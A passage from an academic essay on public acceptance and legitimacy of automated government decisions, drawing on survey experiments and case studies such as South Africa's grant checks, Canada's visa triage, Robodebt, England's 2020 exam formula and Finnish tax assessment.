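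**The United States.** An experiment that varies which authority would use the AI gives stronger evidence. In *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, Schiff, Schiff and colleagues (2023) surveyed 4,198 Americans, telling some that their local sheriff was considering an AI tool and others that the FBI was. The tool would predict where crime was likely in some versions and look for misconduct by officers in others. Half of the respondents also read that the agency lacked the resources and expertise to use the tool fully.

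People trusted the sheriff more than the FBI to use the tool responsibly, by 0.27 points on a five-point scale. They were also more willing to pay taxes for it (0.14 points) and to share their personal data (0.12 points) when the sheriff would use it. But support for the plan was only 0.07 points higher for the sheriff (2.84 versus 2.76, with the difference calculated before rounding), which could be due to chance. If people judged adoption mainly by their trust in the authority, the sheriff's clear advantage in trust should have produced a clearer advantage in support.

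The preference for the sheriff also depended on party. Republicans trusted the sheriff much more than the FBI, by about 0.6 points, while strong Democrats trusted the sheriff slightly less. Most American sheriffs are Republicans, so politics may explain part of the effect. The warning about resources and expertise made no difference, which counts against the idea that people trust an authority because they think it competent. Perhaps respondents had already decided how they felt about the sheriff or the FBI.

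*Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness* (Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest) presents two experiments about Belgian federal plans to use AI to find damaged roads, detect tax fraud and track crowds through their mobile phones. All respondents read about the plans and experts' doubts. Some then read about safeguards, such as supervision by independent lawyers, explainable decisions, checks for discrimination, or civil servants reviewing every result.

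The safeguards hardly changed people's trust in the projects or support for them. Existing attitudes predicted both far better. People who worried about privacy or gave more negative answers on discrimination were less trusting and less supportive. This fits the part of König's conjecture that design features play a small role in judgments about adoption. There is less evidence here about the role of the authority, because Kleizen and colleagues relate trust in government only to people's willingness to share data, not to their support for the projects.

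The Belgian result also differs from Aoki's in Japan, where a promise of human involvement raised trust. The Belgians were judging three projects at once after reading about experts' doubts, so a sentence or two of reassurance from the government may not have been enough.

Together, the three studies provide fairly good evidence that technical features and safeguards can have little effect on how people judge a government's plans. They provide weaker evidence that people rely on trust in the authority instead. The UK and Japanese survey, which used the most general questions about government use, suggests that people may rely mainly on their view of AI itself. However, it measured trust in the government as a whole, and someone may distrust the cabinet but still trust the tax office.

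None of the studies compares the two judgments in the same people. Wenzelburger and colleagues came closest. They had respondents compare and rate several designs that differed in performance, cost and transparency before asking about adoption, but their article analyses only the support for adoption. Relating trust in institutions to the earlier ratings as well would show whether trust matters less for those ratings than for adoption, as König expects.

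### When opinions spill over

The two kinds of acceptance could also influence each other. A good experience with her own claim might make Ruth more favourable to automation elsewhere, and a scandal in another city might make her doubt the letter she receives. König calls such effects spillovers. They can also occur between attitudes to a technology and attitudes to the authority that uses it.

The American experiment found that trust in an authority spills over to its technology, since people trusted the same tool more when the sheriff used it. Spillover between systems also seems common. In interviews, Kleizen and colleagues found that government bodies hoped to earn trust by making each AI project trustworthy, while non-governmental organisations paid little attention to a project's details and generalised from known failures elsewhere. If the public does the same, a careless tax office's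 mistakes may reduce trust in a careful housing office, which can do little about this on its own.

A single bad experience can have a similar effect on one person. One Belgian respondent explained their negative view of automated processes by saying that benefits had stopped because a computer had switched a date with their mother's. The respondent connected a personal case with automation in general, but one comment is not evidence of how many people do this.

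Technology can also change people's opinions of the authority that uses it. Schiff and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment in which merely mentioning licence plate readers lowered trust in the police among people who already trusted them a good deal.

König and Arnesen (2025), in *How government uses of artificial intelligence*, tested whether using AI makes civil servants seem colder. Their 4,569 Norwegian participants read about either a public servant who divides money among schools or a teacher who assesses students, with or without the help of AI. The averages below, on scales from 1 to 5, come from the researchers' preliminary analysis, *AI warmth and competence*.

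| | Public servant, no AI | Public servant with AI | Teacher, no AI | Teacher with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | 3.50 | 2.82 | 4.30 | 2.67 |
| Friendliness | 3.39 | 2.86 | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Good intentions | 3.92 | 3.54 | 4.37 | 3.53 |
| Competence | 3.52 | 2.91 | 4.06 | 2.93 |

König and Arnesen had expected officials who used AI to seem colder but more competent. Both officials did seem colder, but they also seemed less competent. Since every rating fell, using AI may have made a generally bad impression rather than making the officials seem cold in particular. Some people may have thought the teacher was avoiding work a teacher ought to do.

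Acceptance fell by 1.63 points for the teacher and by 0.69 for the public servant. The researchers relate this difference to the teacher's more direct contact with the people affected. Without AI, people rated the teacher well above the public servant, but with AI they rated the two almost the same. A possible alternative explanation is that the teacher had more goodwill to lose. If so, AI may reduce acceptance most in the parts of government that people like best.

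König and Arnesen also conclude that seeming less warm and less competent makes an official's decisions less acceptable. The evidence for this is weaker than for the rest of their argument, because they randomized the use of AI but not the impressions it created. People who disliked the decision-making may have rated the official lower on everything.

The result seems to conflict with Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's survey, in which Americans thought an official using an algorithm was fairer than an official alone, as long as the official always did her own analysis. The Norwegian descriptions may have suggested that AI replaced some of the official's effort, while the American ones presented it as an additional check. If so, an office could limit the damage by making clear what its staff still do themselves.

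In a related Norwegian paper, *How Using Artificial Intelligence in Public Administration Shifts Citizens’ Expectations*, Johannesson and Arnesen found that AI support can also change which traits citizens want in an official. But in both papers people judged individual officials. It is still unknown whether people who see one teacher as cold come to see the school authority or the government the same way.

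### How to test the conjecture

A direct test would ask the same people for both judgments and randomly vary both the system and the authority. For example, participants could read about rent-subsidy software that is right in either 90 or 99 per cent of cases and is run by either the tenant's municipality or a national agency. Researchers would ask participants some weeks earlier how much they trust each body. Random assignment would then determine whether they read about the one they trust more.

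Participants would then say whether the software is well designed, whether they would accept its decision on their own claim, and whether offices throughout the country should use such software. The second question is about delegation and the third about society-wide use. The questions should come in random order with other material between them, so that people don't repeat an earlier answer.

Let A be the effect of higher accuracy on an answer, and T the effect of a more trusted authority. König's conjecture then predicts

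A(design) > A(adoption) and T(adoption) > T(design).

For example, higher accuracy might raise the share of people who call the software well designed by 12 percentage points, but the share who want it used nationwide by only 4. A more trusted authority might raise the same shares by 3 and 10 points. This would support König, because people would be using different criteria for the two judgments. If accuracy instead raised both shares by about 12 points and the authority raised both by about 3, people would be using the same criteria.

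Each effect can be compared across the two questions because the same change in accuracy, or in the authority, applies to both answers. This is better than asking whether accuracy or trust has the larger effect, which would depend on how much the systems and the authorities differed.

The format must also stay the same across questions, so that a side-by-side table does not draw attention to accuracy for only one of them. Half of the participants could see a table for every question, and the other half a single written description. If König's pattern appeared only when the formats differed, the earlier studies would have found a difference between questionnaires.

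Finally, the researchers should ask how often participants think the software makes mistakes. People may assume that an authority they trust buys better software, whatever the description says. Some of what looks like trust in the authority would then be a belief about the software's accuracy, which the authority could prove right or wrong by publishing the software's error rate.

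## What do real cases show about the two kinds of acceptance?

Survey respondents lose nothing by rejecting an automated decision. In real cases, people have lost money for food, university places and visits from their parents, and some protested, sued or gave up. Their actions are better evidence than survey answers about hypothetical systems, but they are harder to interpret because nobody asked the people in these five cases separately whether they accepted automation for themselves and for society.

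### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

South Africa introduced this grant in May 2020 to support working-age adults during the pandemic, and has extended it ever since. It pays 370 rand a month, about 23 US dollars, to people with an income of 624 rand or less. In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, the High Court's ruling on the grant, Twala (2025) explains how software decides who qualifies. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) checks how much money came into an applicant's bank account that month, and the software refuses the grant if the total is above 624 rand. It also searches government records on identity, tax, student aid and unemployment insurance. If these records conflict with the bank's figure, the bank's figure prevails.

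The check uses only addition and a comparison, with no learned model. Its weakness is that it counts deposits as income. If a woman borrows 400 rand from her sister and holds 300 rand for a neighbour, the software counts 700 rand and refuses her, although she has earned nothing.

Brenda Mtshali, a widow who sells tomatoes in Soweto, had more than half a dozen applications refused, according to The Star's *How is South Africa's welfare algorithm failing the poor?* (2025). An automated message told her only that the check had identified a source of income. She suspected the income was loans from relatives, though some refusals came when she had no extra money in her account. When she went to a SASSA office, staff told her to appeal online. She said it was "like shouting into an empty room and only hearing your echo". In form, the message gave a causal reason, the kind that did best in the German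 experiment with refusal letters, but it didn't identify the deposit, so she had nothing specific to dispute.

Appeals went to an independent tribunal, but applicants could not submit evidence they had left out of the original application. A letter from the sister about the loan would have come too late. SASSA's figures show that 98 per cent of 10 million appeals failed in the 2024 financial year. Perhaps most of the refusals were correct, but a tribunal working from the same bank figure as the software cannot tell. In court, the government conceded that the appeal was too narrow.

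Nobody has a reliable error rate for the whole system. Howson, Baduza and colleagues (2025), in *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer*, surveyed 900 poor adults who had gone without the grant in at least one of three months. On average, 76 per cent of them met the criteria each month. This figure doesn't measure the share of all refusals that were wrong, because the survey covered only people who had missed out, including some who had never managed to apply and some who had been approved but received no money.

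In the survey reported in the Institute for Economic Justice's *SRD Exclusions Webinar Presentation* (2026), an alternative source of income was the stated reason for 71.0 per cent of refusals, but only 24.1 per cent of respondents had enough money to disqualify them. If both figures describe the same group, at least 66 per cent of the refusals on this ground were mistaken. The institute employed the researchers and brought the court case, so it had an interest in finding errors.

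Grant approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, when new regulations made applications online-only and cut the income limit from 595 to 350 rand. In Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), the legal scholar Mark Gaffley attributes the fall to the digital process, but the software can't be the only cause because the income limit also fell. The government raised the limit to 624 rand after another lawsuit.

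In January 2025, Twala declared the online-only rule, the bank check, the database checks and the ban on new evidence unconstitutional. He held that income means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments. He accepted that public money needs protection against fraud and did not object to verification itself. But the government had budgeted for only 10.5 million of the 18.3 million people it estimated were eligible, and he concluded that the checks were meant to keep the number of recipients down. If he was right, the software did what the finance ministry wanted, so the ministry suffered no agency loss. The loss fell on applicants and on the parliament that had passed a law to help them.

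The government appealed. Damons (2026) describes the Supreme Court of Appeal hearing of 25 August 2026 in *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. Counsel for SASSA said that about 15 million people were in the system and that human processing would cause "administrative paralysis". He accepted that outdated records could wrongly exclude people, but said those people could appeal. One judge asked why people too poor to buy a phone could not get help at an office instead. Roberts (2026) reports in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* that the campaigners put the databases' error rate at 33 per cent. Damons (2026) reports in *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* that the court had still not ruled by 25 November, when about 8 million people were receiving the grant.

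Some people who objected to the South African system still accepted automation. Kgothatso Sibanda of Black Sash, a charity that helps applicants, told The Star, "Yes to digitization, but no to leaving people behind". She wanted online and in-person services side by side, while Mtshali did not want to deal with a computer at all. The government remains committed to automated checks. It plans to compare recipients with more public records through a new data platform, as GroundUp's *South Africa* (2026) reports. Campaigners' lawsuits don't show whether taxpayers approve of this plan or have even heard of it.

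### Canada's visa triage

The South African software refuses people by itself, but Canada's visitor visa software cannot, so it is much harder to tell what applicants think of the Canadian software.

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) began using software to sort online applications from China and India in 2018. It extended this to all other countries in January 2022, according to its *Question Period Note*. The software separates routine applications from complex ones. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) lists applications from some people whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years as an example of routine ones. The software approves the eligibility of routine applicants, and an officer then checks whether they are admissible and makes the final decision, according to the Government of Canada's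 *Uses of technology across the department*. Only an officer can refuse a visa.

This system does use a learned model, which *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes as a decision tree. A decision tree divides past applications by a series of simple questions until most applications in each group have the same outcome. Government scientists who reviewed the model suggested trying more complex models, but IRCC kept the tree because it is easier to explain.

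Officers see neither the sorting rules nor the software's analysis of a file. This should prevent them from simply following the software's advice, although an officer who receives only complex files might guess why.

IRCC published an impact assessment, as Canada's directive requires. It rates the system's overall impact as moderate and its effect on people's rights as "little to no impact". Only nine of its 65 questions about risk ask for a written explanation, and many of the documents it mentions, including those on bias testing, are not public. A refused applicant can ask Canada's Federal Court to review the officer's decision. But according to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, applicants often can't tell whether the sorting affected their case, so they would struggle to challenge it.

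Das and colleagues compared the assessment with 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about immigration to Canada. In one post, a traveller's friend described how Canada had refused him a transit visa for a four-hour layover, partly for lack of funds. The traveller had reported 1,500 Canadian dollars for the stay, and the friend asked if that wasn't enough. Other people shared their waiting times to help predict how long they would wait, or asked if a US visa would speed up the process. A pregnant woman in Canada feared that a second refusal would keep her parents away when her baby was born.

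The study concludes that IRCC's disclosures satisfy auditors but do little to help applicants understand what happens to them. The posts support this for refusals and delays in general, but they are weak evidence about the software. Only about 5 per cent (roughly 160) were in the groups about visitor visas, and applicants rarely discussed algorithms. Officers had made every refusal they complained about, and the same posts might have appeared if clerks had sorted the files by hand. People whose visas arrived quickly also had little reason to post. Das and colleagues do not treat the posts as representative of public opinion.

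Most people in these discussions wanted to know how to succeed next time and didn't dispute Canada's right to refuse visas. They resemble Ingrid, who objected to her own refusal but not to the system. But people who need a visa have to adapt to whatever system Canada uses, so their silence about it is poor evidence that they approve.

Visas also complicate König's idea of societal acceptance, because most of the people affected live outside the society whose government runs the system. Canadian voters might welcome faster processing that never applies to them, while some applicants abroad, who have no vote, wait longer. A survey of only one group would miss the other's views.

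### Robodebt in Australia

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits, which ran on a large scale from 2016 to 2019. Before the scheme, officials compared people's reported income with tax records and looked into about 20,000 cases a year. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in 2017 that the government expected about 783,000 cases in the first full year of the automated scheme.

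The software used arithmetic that anyone could do by hand. It divided a person's annual income, as recorded by the tax office, by the 26 fortnights in a year. Suppose a woman earns 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, 26,000 dollars in all. She then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. The software would average her income to 1,000 dollars a fortnight and treat that amount as unreported income for every fortnight she was on benefits.

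South Africa's bank check has the opposite flaw, since it covers only one month instead of the whole year. Averaging would have saved Ingrid's rent subsidy, but it created false debts for Australians with irregular work. In both countries, officials chose the wrong calculation and the software carried it out correctly.

Letters asked people to confirm or correct their income online, sometimes for years long past. The first letters did not include the scheme's helpline number. If someone didn't reply or couldn't find old payslips, the software used the average, usually without an official checking the result. This shifted the burden of proof about the debt from the government to the recipient.

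The government's own lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law. From March 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled in individual cases that an average could not prove a debt. An appeal would have brought the question into open court, but the government did not appeal and continued to use averaging for everyone else. It did not concede that such a debt was invalid until November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by a former student, Deanna Amato.

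When the Federal Court approved a settlement in June 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy said the government had unlawfully claimed about 1.76 billion Australian dollars from some 433,000 people. About 381,000 of them had paid a total of 751 million. The government had already agreed to refund the money, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay another 475 million in compensation.

A Royal Commission under the former judge Catherine Holmes reported in July 2023. It called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and referred several people for possible civil or criminal proceedings. It had heard from two mothers whose sons had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts. It still proposed a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to audit them, rather than an end to automation.

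The payments show that behaviour can be a misleading measure of acceptance. Most people paid, but the government could send debt collectors and take money out of tax refunds. Some recipients probably also assumed that the government's figures must be right. Others began sharing their stories in a campaign called #NotMyDebt around the end of 2016, and the Senate held an inquiry the next year, but the scheme continued. The government's re-election in May 2019 hardly shows that voters approved of Robodebt.

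### England's exam grades in 2020

The British government cancelled school exams in England in March 2020 because of the pandemic. For A-levels, the exams that decide most university places, teachers instead graded and ranked their pupils in each subject. The regulator, Ofqual, expected teachers to be generous. Their grades would have raised the share of A and A* grades from about 25 to about 38 per cent, so Ofqual used a formula to bring results into line with earlier years.

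For each school, subject and grade, the formula was in essence

P = C + r × (q − p).

P is the share of pupils who should get the grade, and C is the share who got it at that school in recent years. The other terms adjust for differences between this year's pupils and earlier ones. Here, q is the share of this year's group predicted to get the grade, based on national data and their earlier exams; p is the same prediction for the previous groups; and r is the fraction of this year's pupils whose earlier results are on record.

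Suppose that 10 per cent of a school's pupils used to get an A* in history, that q is 14 per cent and p is 12 per cent, and that all the earlier results are on record. Then P is 12 per cent, so in a class of 25, the three pupils whom the teacher ranked highest get an A*. A pupil's own work affects the result only through the ranking. If nobody at the school had received an A* for years, even an exceptional pupil was unlikely to get one.

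The formula used statistics from past results but no machine learning. In very small classes it kept the teachers' more generous grades, which favoured private schools because they had more of these classes.

Ofqual consulted the public in April 2020 and received more than 12,000 responses, most of which supported its aims. When results came out on 13 August, the formula had lowered about 39 per cent of teachers' grades. Pupils received no individual explanation of their grades. Their school could appeal over faulty data, but pupils could not challenge the teacher's ranking. Within days, pupils were protesting outside the education ministry and chanting against the algorithm. On 17 August the government reversed its decision and let pupils keep the teacher's grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher. The head of Ofqual resigned the following week.

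In this case, people seem to have accepted a system and then rejected its decisions about themselves, although the protesters were not necessarily the people who had answered the consultation. The consultation also described the aim of keeping grades comparable between years, which is easy to support before anyone knows whose grade will fall.

Some people were in Omar's position. Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an 18-year-old from west London, had received good grades but still started a petition and threatened legal action over the formula. The protests therefore included some sociotropic objections, about what the formula did to pupils at other schools. They don't show how common such objections were among pupils who were happy with their results, because most of those pupils had no reason to appear in the news.

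In March 2021 the United Kingdom's Office for Statistics Regulation published a review of the affair, which found that Ofqual had worked carefully in difficult circumstances but that winning public confidence required more than a technically sound model. Roger Taylor, who chaired Ofqual, told members of parliament that the basic mistake had been to believe the public would ever accept the plan. His conclusion may be too sweeping, because any method would have had to lower many of the teachers' grades to keep results in line with earlier years, and pupils might have been just as angry if a committee of examiners had lowered them.

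### Finnish tax assessment

Tax assessment in Finland has caused no comparable scandal. The Tax Administration collects data from employers, banks and others, and sends people a pre-filled tax return each spring. Those who find nothing wrong do not have to reply. For an employee with a salary and a few deductions, the software mainly applies fixed rules to reported figures. Officials handle the cases that the software sets aside and many of the objections.

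The return shows people the income and deductions behind the calculation while they can still correct them. If SASSA had likewise shown Mtshali the deposits it counted, she could have identified the loan before the refusal.

The main challenge to the system came from the Deputy Parliamentary Ombudsman, Maija Sakslin. In November 2019, after complaints about tax decisions, she found that Finnish law did not provide an adequate basis for automated tax decisions. She also criticised the lack of clarity about which officials were responsible for them, because Finland's constitution makes officials answerable for the lawfulness of their acts. Parliament responded with general rules that took effect in May 2023. An authority may automate a decision only if the case needs no individual judgment or an official has already made that judgment. It must tell people that the decision was automated, and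 they can usually have a person reconsider it free of charge.

A Finn who leaves the return unanswered may have checked every figure, may trust the tax office, or may not have opened the envelope, and the tax office cannot tell which. Many people are probably content, since the system saves them work and most can recognise their own salary. But their silence does not prove that nothing is wrong. In the years before 2019, the software was making decisions on a doubtful legal basis, and few taxpayers could have known.

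### Comparing the cases

| Case | What the software did | What people received | What humans did | What led to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South African grant | Compared a month's deposits with a limit | A standard message | Little before an appeal | A court ruling, now under appeal |
| Canadian visas | Sorted applications with a learned model | An officer's standard grounds for refusal | Made every refusal | No major change so far |
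| Robodebt | Divided annual income by 26 | A request to confirm income, then a debt | Seldom checked the debts | A court case |
| Exam grades | Fitted grades to a school's past results | A grade | Ranked the pupils | Protests |
| Finnish tax | Applied tax rules to reported income | The figures behind the tax | Handled exceptions and objections | An ombudsman's criticism |

The software's complexity was a poor predictor of how much harm or protest it caused. Robodebt and the South African check did the most damage, and both used simple arithmetic. The only learned model attracted little discussion among the people it sorted. Surveys about "AI in government" and laws that apply only to learned models might therefore miss the systems that have hurt people most.

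Protest stopped the exam formula in four days, while Robodebt lasted more than two years after its first defeats at the tribunal. One likely reason is that pupils all got their grades on the same morning and could compare them, and had teachers who could confirm that they deserved better. Australians received their letters one at a time, often about jobs they barely remembered, and could assume the mistake was their own. The pupils' parents probably also had more political influence than people on benefits. In the exam case, the government also had an alternative ready, because the teachers' grades already existed.

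If this is right, societal rejection depends partly on whether affected people can find each other. An appeal does not connect them. Campaigns like #NotMyDebt let people discover that others had the same problem. The Canadian forums did too, though people there mostly used this knowledge to prepare better applications.

The cases contain both mixed positions that König's framework predicts. Parfitt-Ford had no complaint about his own grades but opposed the formula. Canadian visa applicants complained about their own refusals but mostly did not attack the system, which is a weaker version of the reverse position. Sibanda's position is harder to place. Like the Australian Royal Commission, she accepted digital government in principle but rejected one form of it.

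These five cases do not show how common each position is, and scandals are overrepresented in published cases. If 10 of 1,000 government systems failed badly, and researchers wrote about eight of those failures and two of the other systems, failures would be 1 per cent of all systems but 80 per cent of published cases. The selection here has the same bias, with several disputed systems and only one that drew little controversy. Failures that nobody investigated are also missing, because courts and inquiries produce the best records.

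Any of several things could explain why few people in Finland protest, so no single safeguard can be given the credit. Finnish taxpayers can see the data behind a decision, correct that data easily and get a person to look at an objection. They also trust their authorities more than people in most countries do, and a mistake in a tax return seldom leaves anyone without food. In Australia, a tribunal reached the right answer, but the scheme continued. The tribunal could decide only the case in front of it, and the government was determined to ignore the wider point, so its failure to stop the scheme doesn't prove that tribunals are useless.

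A gradual reform would give researchers a better chance to isolate a cause. If the Supreme Court of Appeal upholds the South African ruling, SASSA will have to accept new evidence in appeals and let people apply at its offices. It could introduce the new appeals in some provinces, chosen by lot, a few months before the others. Researchers could then ask refused applicants in both groups of provinces whether they accept the software's decisions about themselves, and ask other residents whether they want software checks for more benefits.

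## Does public acceptance make automated decisions legitimate?

Acceptance is a fact about what people think or do, while acceptability is about whether they ought to accept something, which no survey can settle. Piet believes that a housing office should not refuse anyone until a person has read the file. This is a claim about acceptability, so he could be right even if every other tenant were happy with automated refusals.

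Perceived and actual legitimacy can differ in the same way, and Stone and Mittelstadt expect this especially often with automated decisions. People seldom re-examine a system they deal with every day, software looks objective, and suppliers often keep its workings secret. Finnish taxpayers, for example, for years raised few objections to automated assessments with a doubtful legal basis. Stone and Mittelstadt still want researchers to measure whether people believe a system is legitimate, because public disapproval can push an authority to change and helps campaigners who want to abolish a system.

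### The argument from acceptance

Much of the interest in perceived fairness depends on an argument that researchers seldom spell out:

1. Public authorities need public support.
2. People support an authority if they think it decides fairly.
3. Measures that make automated decisions seem fairer therefore justify automation.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach think public perceptions matter because a democracy should respond in some way to citizens' preferences about procedures, and because perceived fairness affects legitimacy and compliance. They don't claim that these perceptions justify a system.

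Authorities do need public support, but they do not need everyone's support equally. The British government gave up its exam formula within days of the protests, while Robodebt went on collecting money from people on benefits for years. Claimants have to deal with the benefits office whatever they think of it. The need for support therefore gives a government a strong reason to satisfy people with political influence and a much weaker one to satisfy the poor.

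Tyler's research on police and courts supports the premise about fairness, but the evidence on automation is less clear. Safeguards hardly changed Belgians' support for their government's AI plans, and in the UK and Japan support depended more on whether people thought AI was beneficial than on their trust in government. Perceived fairness is probably one of several influences.

Even if both premises were true, they would show only that it is useful for an authority to seem fair, not that its decisions are justified. Empty reasons and nominal human review can both raise fairness ratings without protecting anyone from a mistake. Research in China by Fu, Xu and Zhang found that following legal forms made policies seem more legitimate, even without guaranteed rights or independent courts. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri, 2026) reports that this was true even of online censorship, which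 few people would consider justified just because it followed legal forms.

If one repaired the argument by requiring that a measure also make decisions fairer in fact, the actual fairness would justify the decisions, and the perception of fairness would add only public support.

### Are compliance and consent valuable in themselves?

A defender of the argument can reply that acceptance is more than a convenience for the authorities. When people follow rules willingly, the state needs fewer fines and debt collectors. And in a democracy, nobody has the authority to tell citizens which systems they ought to accept. If most of them have heard the arguments and still want software to decide benefit claims, it would be arrogant for a philosopher to overrule them.

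Whether compliance is good depends on what people comply with, so the point about compliance is weaker than it looks. Under Robodebt, many Australians paid debts they did not owe, and it would have been better if they had refused.

Consent also counts only if it is informed and voluntary, and Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that consent to automated decisions usually meets either condition. Many people don't know that software is involved, and a tenant can't take her claim to another housing office. Poorer people have the fewest alternatives, so if legitimacy depended on consent, these systems would be least legitimate for the people who rely on them most. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best make low-stakes uses legitimate.

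They also consider John Rawls's idea of public reason, which requires a justification that no reasonable person would reject. They think it suits basic constitutional questions better than detailed ones. Reasonable people will disagree, for example, about how many honest claimants an office may wrongly flag to catch one fraudster.

Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, in which citizens have equal influence over who holds power and within what limits. Voters wouldn't need to design software, because a parliament could regulate automated decisions as it does insurance, where it decides who may sell policies and on what terms without setting each premium. In practice, wealthier citizens have more influence than poorer ones, so Stone and Mittelstadt treat legitimacy as a matter of degree.

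The defender is right that citizens' views count, but they count most when people express them through a procedure that binds the authority. By this standard, automated tax assessment in Finland became more legitimate when parliament passed rules for it, even if no taxpayer's opinion changed.

### Calo and Citron on why agencies hold power

An authority may also lose the qualities for which it received its power. Calo and Citron (2021) make this argument in *The Automated Administrative State* about the United States, where the constitution gives Congress the power to make laws. Agencies are usually allowed to exercise so much of that power because they have expertise, can respond flexibly to new problems and can use discretion in individual cases. Calo and Citron argue that agencies give up these advantages when they rely on software that their officials cannot understand or adjust, and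 that Congress might then just as well hire the software company itself.

The main example is home care for disabled people in Arkansas. Nurses used to interview each person, work through 286 questions and set the weekly hours of help, up to 56. In 2016 the state's Department of Human Services replaced the nurses' judgment with an algorithm that sorted people into tiers. Officials said the algorithm would cost less than nurses and would not show favouritism.

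The algorithm recorded that a person with an amputated foot had no foot problems. It gave someone with quadriplegia, dementia and schizophrenia the same care as someone with quadriplegia alone. Disabled residents who sued had lost 43 per cent of their care on average. At the trial, the algorithm's designer checked one woman's case by hand and found an error that the department had missed. A federal judge barred the department from automating these decisions until it could explain them.

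Calo and Citron acknowledge that lawsuits tend to reveal the worst systems, and that most of their examples come from states, while their theory mainly concerns federal agencies. They also accept that officials could become experts in their software. They don't want agencies to abandon technology, which many adopted because legislatures had underfunded them. They propose that an agency adopt a tool only if it strengthens the qualities that justify the agency's power.

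Stone and Mittelstadt object that expertise affects how well someone uses power but doesn't entitle them to it. Being a gifted investor, for example, doesn't give someone the right to manage a friend's money. This is a good objection to the idea that expertise alone creates a right to decide, but it only partly answers Calo and Citron. If a legislature gave an agency power on the understanding that experts would use it, the agency's claim to that power weakens when the experts no longer understand the decisions. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that breaking the conditions on a power can make its use illegitimate.

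The argument applies less well to simple rules. A program that compares Ingrid's income with a limit replaces very little expertise, and German law already allows full automation only in cases without discretion.

### Input, throughput and output legitimacy

Political scientists often distinguish three kinds of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from citizens' influence over the rules, throughput legitimacy from an open and accountable process, and output legitimacy from good results. Fritz Scharpf distinguished input from output, and Vivien Schmidt later added throughput. Grimmelikhuijsen and Meijer (2022), in *Legitimacy of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, identify six threats that algorithms pose to these three kinds.

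The Arkansas system failed in all three respects:

- **Input:** When the department consulted the public on its new rules, it did not explain that software would replace human assessors. A state judge stopped the system for this reason.
- **Throughput:** Officials could not explain the decisions or find the errors in them.
- **Output:** Severely disabled people spent hours alone without food, medicine or help to use the toilet.

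Fixing one of these failures would not have fixed the others. The software could still have miscounted an amputee's needs after a proper consultation, and nobody could have explained the decisions to the people affected even if the hours had been accurate.

TU Kaiserslautern's *New article on the legitimacy gap of algorithmic decision-making* describes a proposal by Georg Wenzelburger and Pascal König to address this gap by involving stakeholders. In a later experiment by König and others, however, people cared more about a system's effectiveness than about stakeholder involvement. A reform can therefore make a system more legitimate without making it much more popular.

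### Democracy and the source of authority

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2024), the political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal argue that good results are not enough to make the governance of AI legitimate, because judging it by its effects overlooks the procedures behind it. Their earlier paper, *On the Normative Importance of the Distinction Between ‘Governance of AI’* (2023), distinguishes the rules that govern AI from the use of AI to govern people and explains what would make each legitimate.

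Citizens authorise a parliament by electing it, and the parliament authorises a housing office to decide claims. This creates a "chain of legitimacy" from the people affected to the office. Erman and Furendal see no objection in principle to an office using AI to decide welfare applications within an existing legal framework. But they argue that AI cannot be the original source of authority, even if it chose better policies, because citizens must be able to set their common goals together as equals.

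König's delegation chain has the same links, but he asks whether people can hold anyone in it accountable, while Erman and Furendal ask whether power can be traced back to citizens at all. The software supplier is probably the weakest link, because its engineers have no mandate for the policy choices they make unless the office or parliament gives them one.

Furendal's *Automated Decision-Making in the Public Sector* and Erman's *Automated Public Decision-Making and Democratic Legitimacy*, related conference abstracts with the same text, add that a few multinational companies will probably build most of these systems for a world market. Such systems may fit local laws and data poorly. The abstracts suggest that transparent, accountable software with fixed rules may be enough for routine, low-stakes decisions. Decisions involving value judgments, however, cannot be left entirely to machine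 learning without losing democratic legitimacy.

Routine decisions often have high stakes. South Africa's bank check applied one fixed rule, but it could leave a person without money for food. Someone also made a value judgment when deciding that a loan from a sister should count as income.

### Legitimacy as recognition

Abiri defines legitimacy as a widespread belief, among the people subject to a power, that its use is rightful. A system can perform well without earning this belief. Social media, for example, made it much easier to publish and organise, but people still questioned why a few companies should set the rules.

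Abiri thinks law can help in two ways. "Thin" legality means published, stable rules that officials apply consistently. "Thick" legality also requires that the political community make the rules and that people receive reasons they can understand and can challenge decisions. For example, a housing office could have its scoring rules adopted through public regulation, publish them in plain language with a record of every change, and offer an impartial appeal with a deadline.

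Abiri also warns against "legitimacy-washing", in which organisations display procedures that change nothing. This warning is hard to reconcile with defining legitimacy as only a belief, because a sham that fooled everyone would then be legitimate. Abiri can reply that belief based on form alone is fragile, but a sham review might go unnoticed for decades. We would need a standard other than belief to explain what is wrong with it in the meantime.

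### Two hard cases

The views differ most clearly when public opinion and the quality of a system point in opposite directions.

A majority can approve of a system that burdens a small group. Suppose a town has 950 residents who do not claim benefits and 50 who do, and that 570 of the non-claimants and 10 of the claimants support software that is faster but makes more mistakes. Overall support is 58 per cent, although four in five of the people who would suffer from the mistakes oppose the software.

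*False Consensus Biases AI Against Vulnerable Stakeholders* (2024) surveyed 2,449 people in the United States and the UK about using AI to allocate welfare benefits. People were generally willing to accept slightly less accuracy for faster decisions, but claimants were more reluctant than non-claimants. Non-claimants consistently overestimated claimants' willingness, even when paid for accurate guesses.

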